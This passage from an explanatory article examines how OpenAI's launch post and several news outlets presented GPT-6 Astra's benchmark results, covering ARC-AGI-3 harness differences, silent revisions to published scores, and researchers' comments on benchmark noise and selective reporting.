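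ARC Prize could mark the upper limit of its scale in a similar way. Astra's Provider Adapter scores are all so close to 100% that they can't show how much harder a game Astra could have solved.

### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

ARC Prize labelled each of Astra's two scores with the harness used. A table of abstract reasoning results in OpenAI's launch post listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed, but not that the other two models had used the official one.

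OpenAI knew from its July experiment with Sol how much these settings mattered, and it could have printed Astra's 62.7% next to the 7.8%.

News outlets repeated the figures without the footnote. The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that Astra had scored 99.9% on a benchmark "where its predecessor scored just 7.8%". *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, from the same outlet, used Kamradt's remark about human parity as evidence that the claims were "not marketing alone", since an independent foundation runs the benchmark. The testing was independent, but that did not make the comparison with Sol fair.

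SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* rounded the results up further, reporting that Astra had achieved "perfect scores" on three benchmarks. One was FrontierMath Tier 4, for which the same article gave a score of 98%. It also said Tier 4 had 50 problems, although only 43 remained after the June correction.

The Next Web later corrected its comparison in another article, but that article's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrects. Every ARC-AGI-3 score, including the 62.7%, comes from a model working through some harness. The article also notes that Chollet, the benchmark's creator, gave that score as 66% in a post, which could add to the confusion.

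The qualifications attached to human baselines get dropped in the same way. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder's headline reported a $2 million offer for any AI that "matches untrained humans". But a system that only matched the average untrained tester would score about 48%, not 100%.

### OpenAI's changing launch figures

OpenAI also changed several numbers after it published the post. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon. It told Fortune that it could not disclose why, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. The table shows some of the changes to the numbers.

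| Result | First version | Early evening, 3 September | Evening, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, internal ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI later restored Fable 5.1's 87.8% and Sol's 5.5%. It said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Some of the changes favoured its competitors; for example, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark.

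The FrontierMath percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Astra solved 40 problems in every version. Fable 5.1's count went from 36 to 32, then to 34 and back to 36, so Astra's lead doubled from four problems to eight before returning to four. A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so Fable 5.1's four-problem drop was nearly ten points, more than noise of that size would explain.

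Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change on the hallucination test was noise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra does not give the number of questions. On a test of 100 questions, 4.2% and 2% would be about four errors and two, a difference that could easily be chance. On 10,000 questions, they would be 420 and 200, a difference that chance could not easily explain. Reuel and Hardy also said that rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers, known in the industry as "benchmaxxing", is quick and good for marketing.

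Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading often still change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

Such a note, even one sentence long, could have explained why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed from 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, the first for maximum reasoning effort and the second for high effort. OpenAI had apparently only switched to the better of two existing runs, in line with its stated policy of reporting the best score at any effort.
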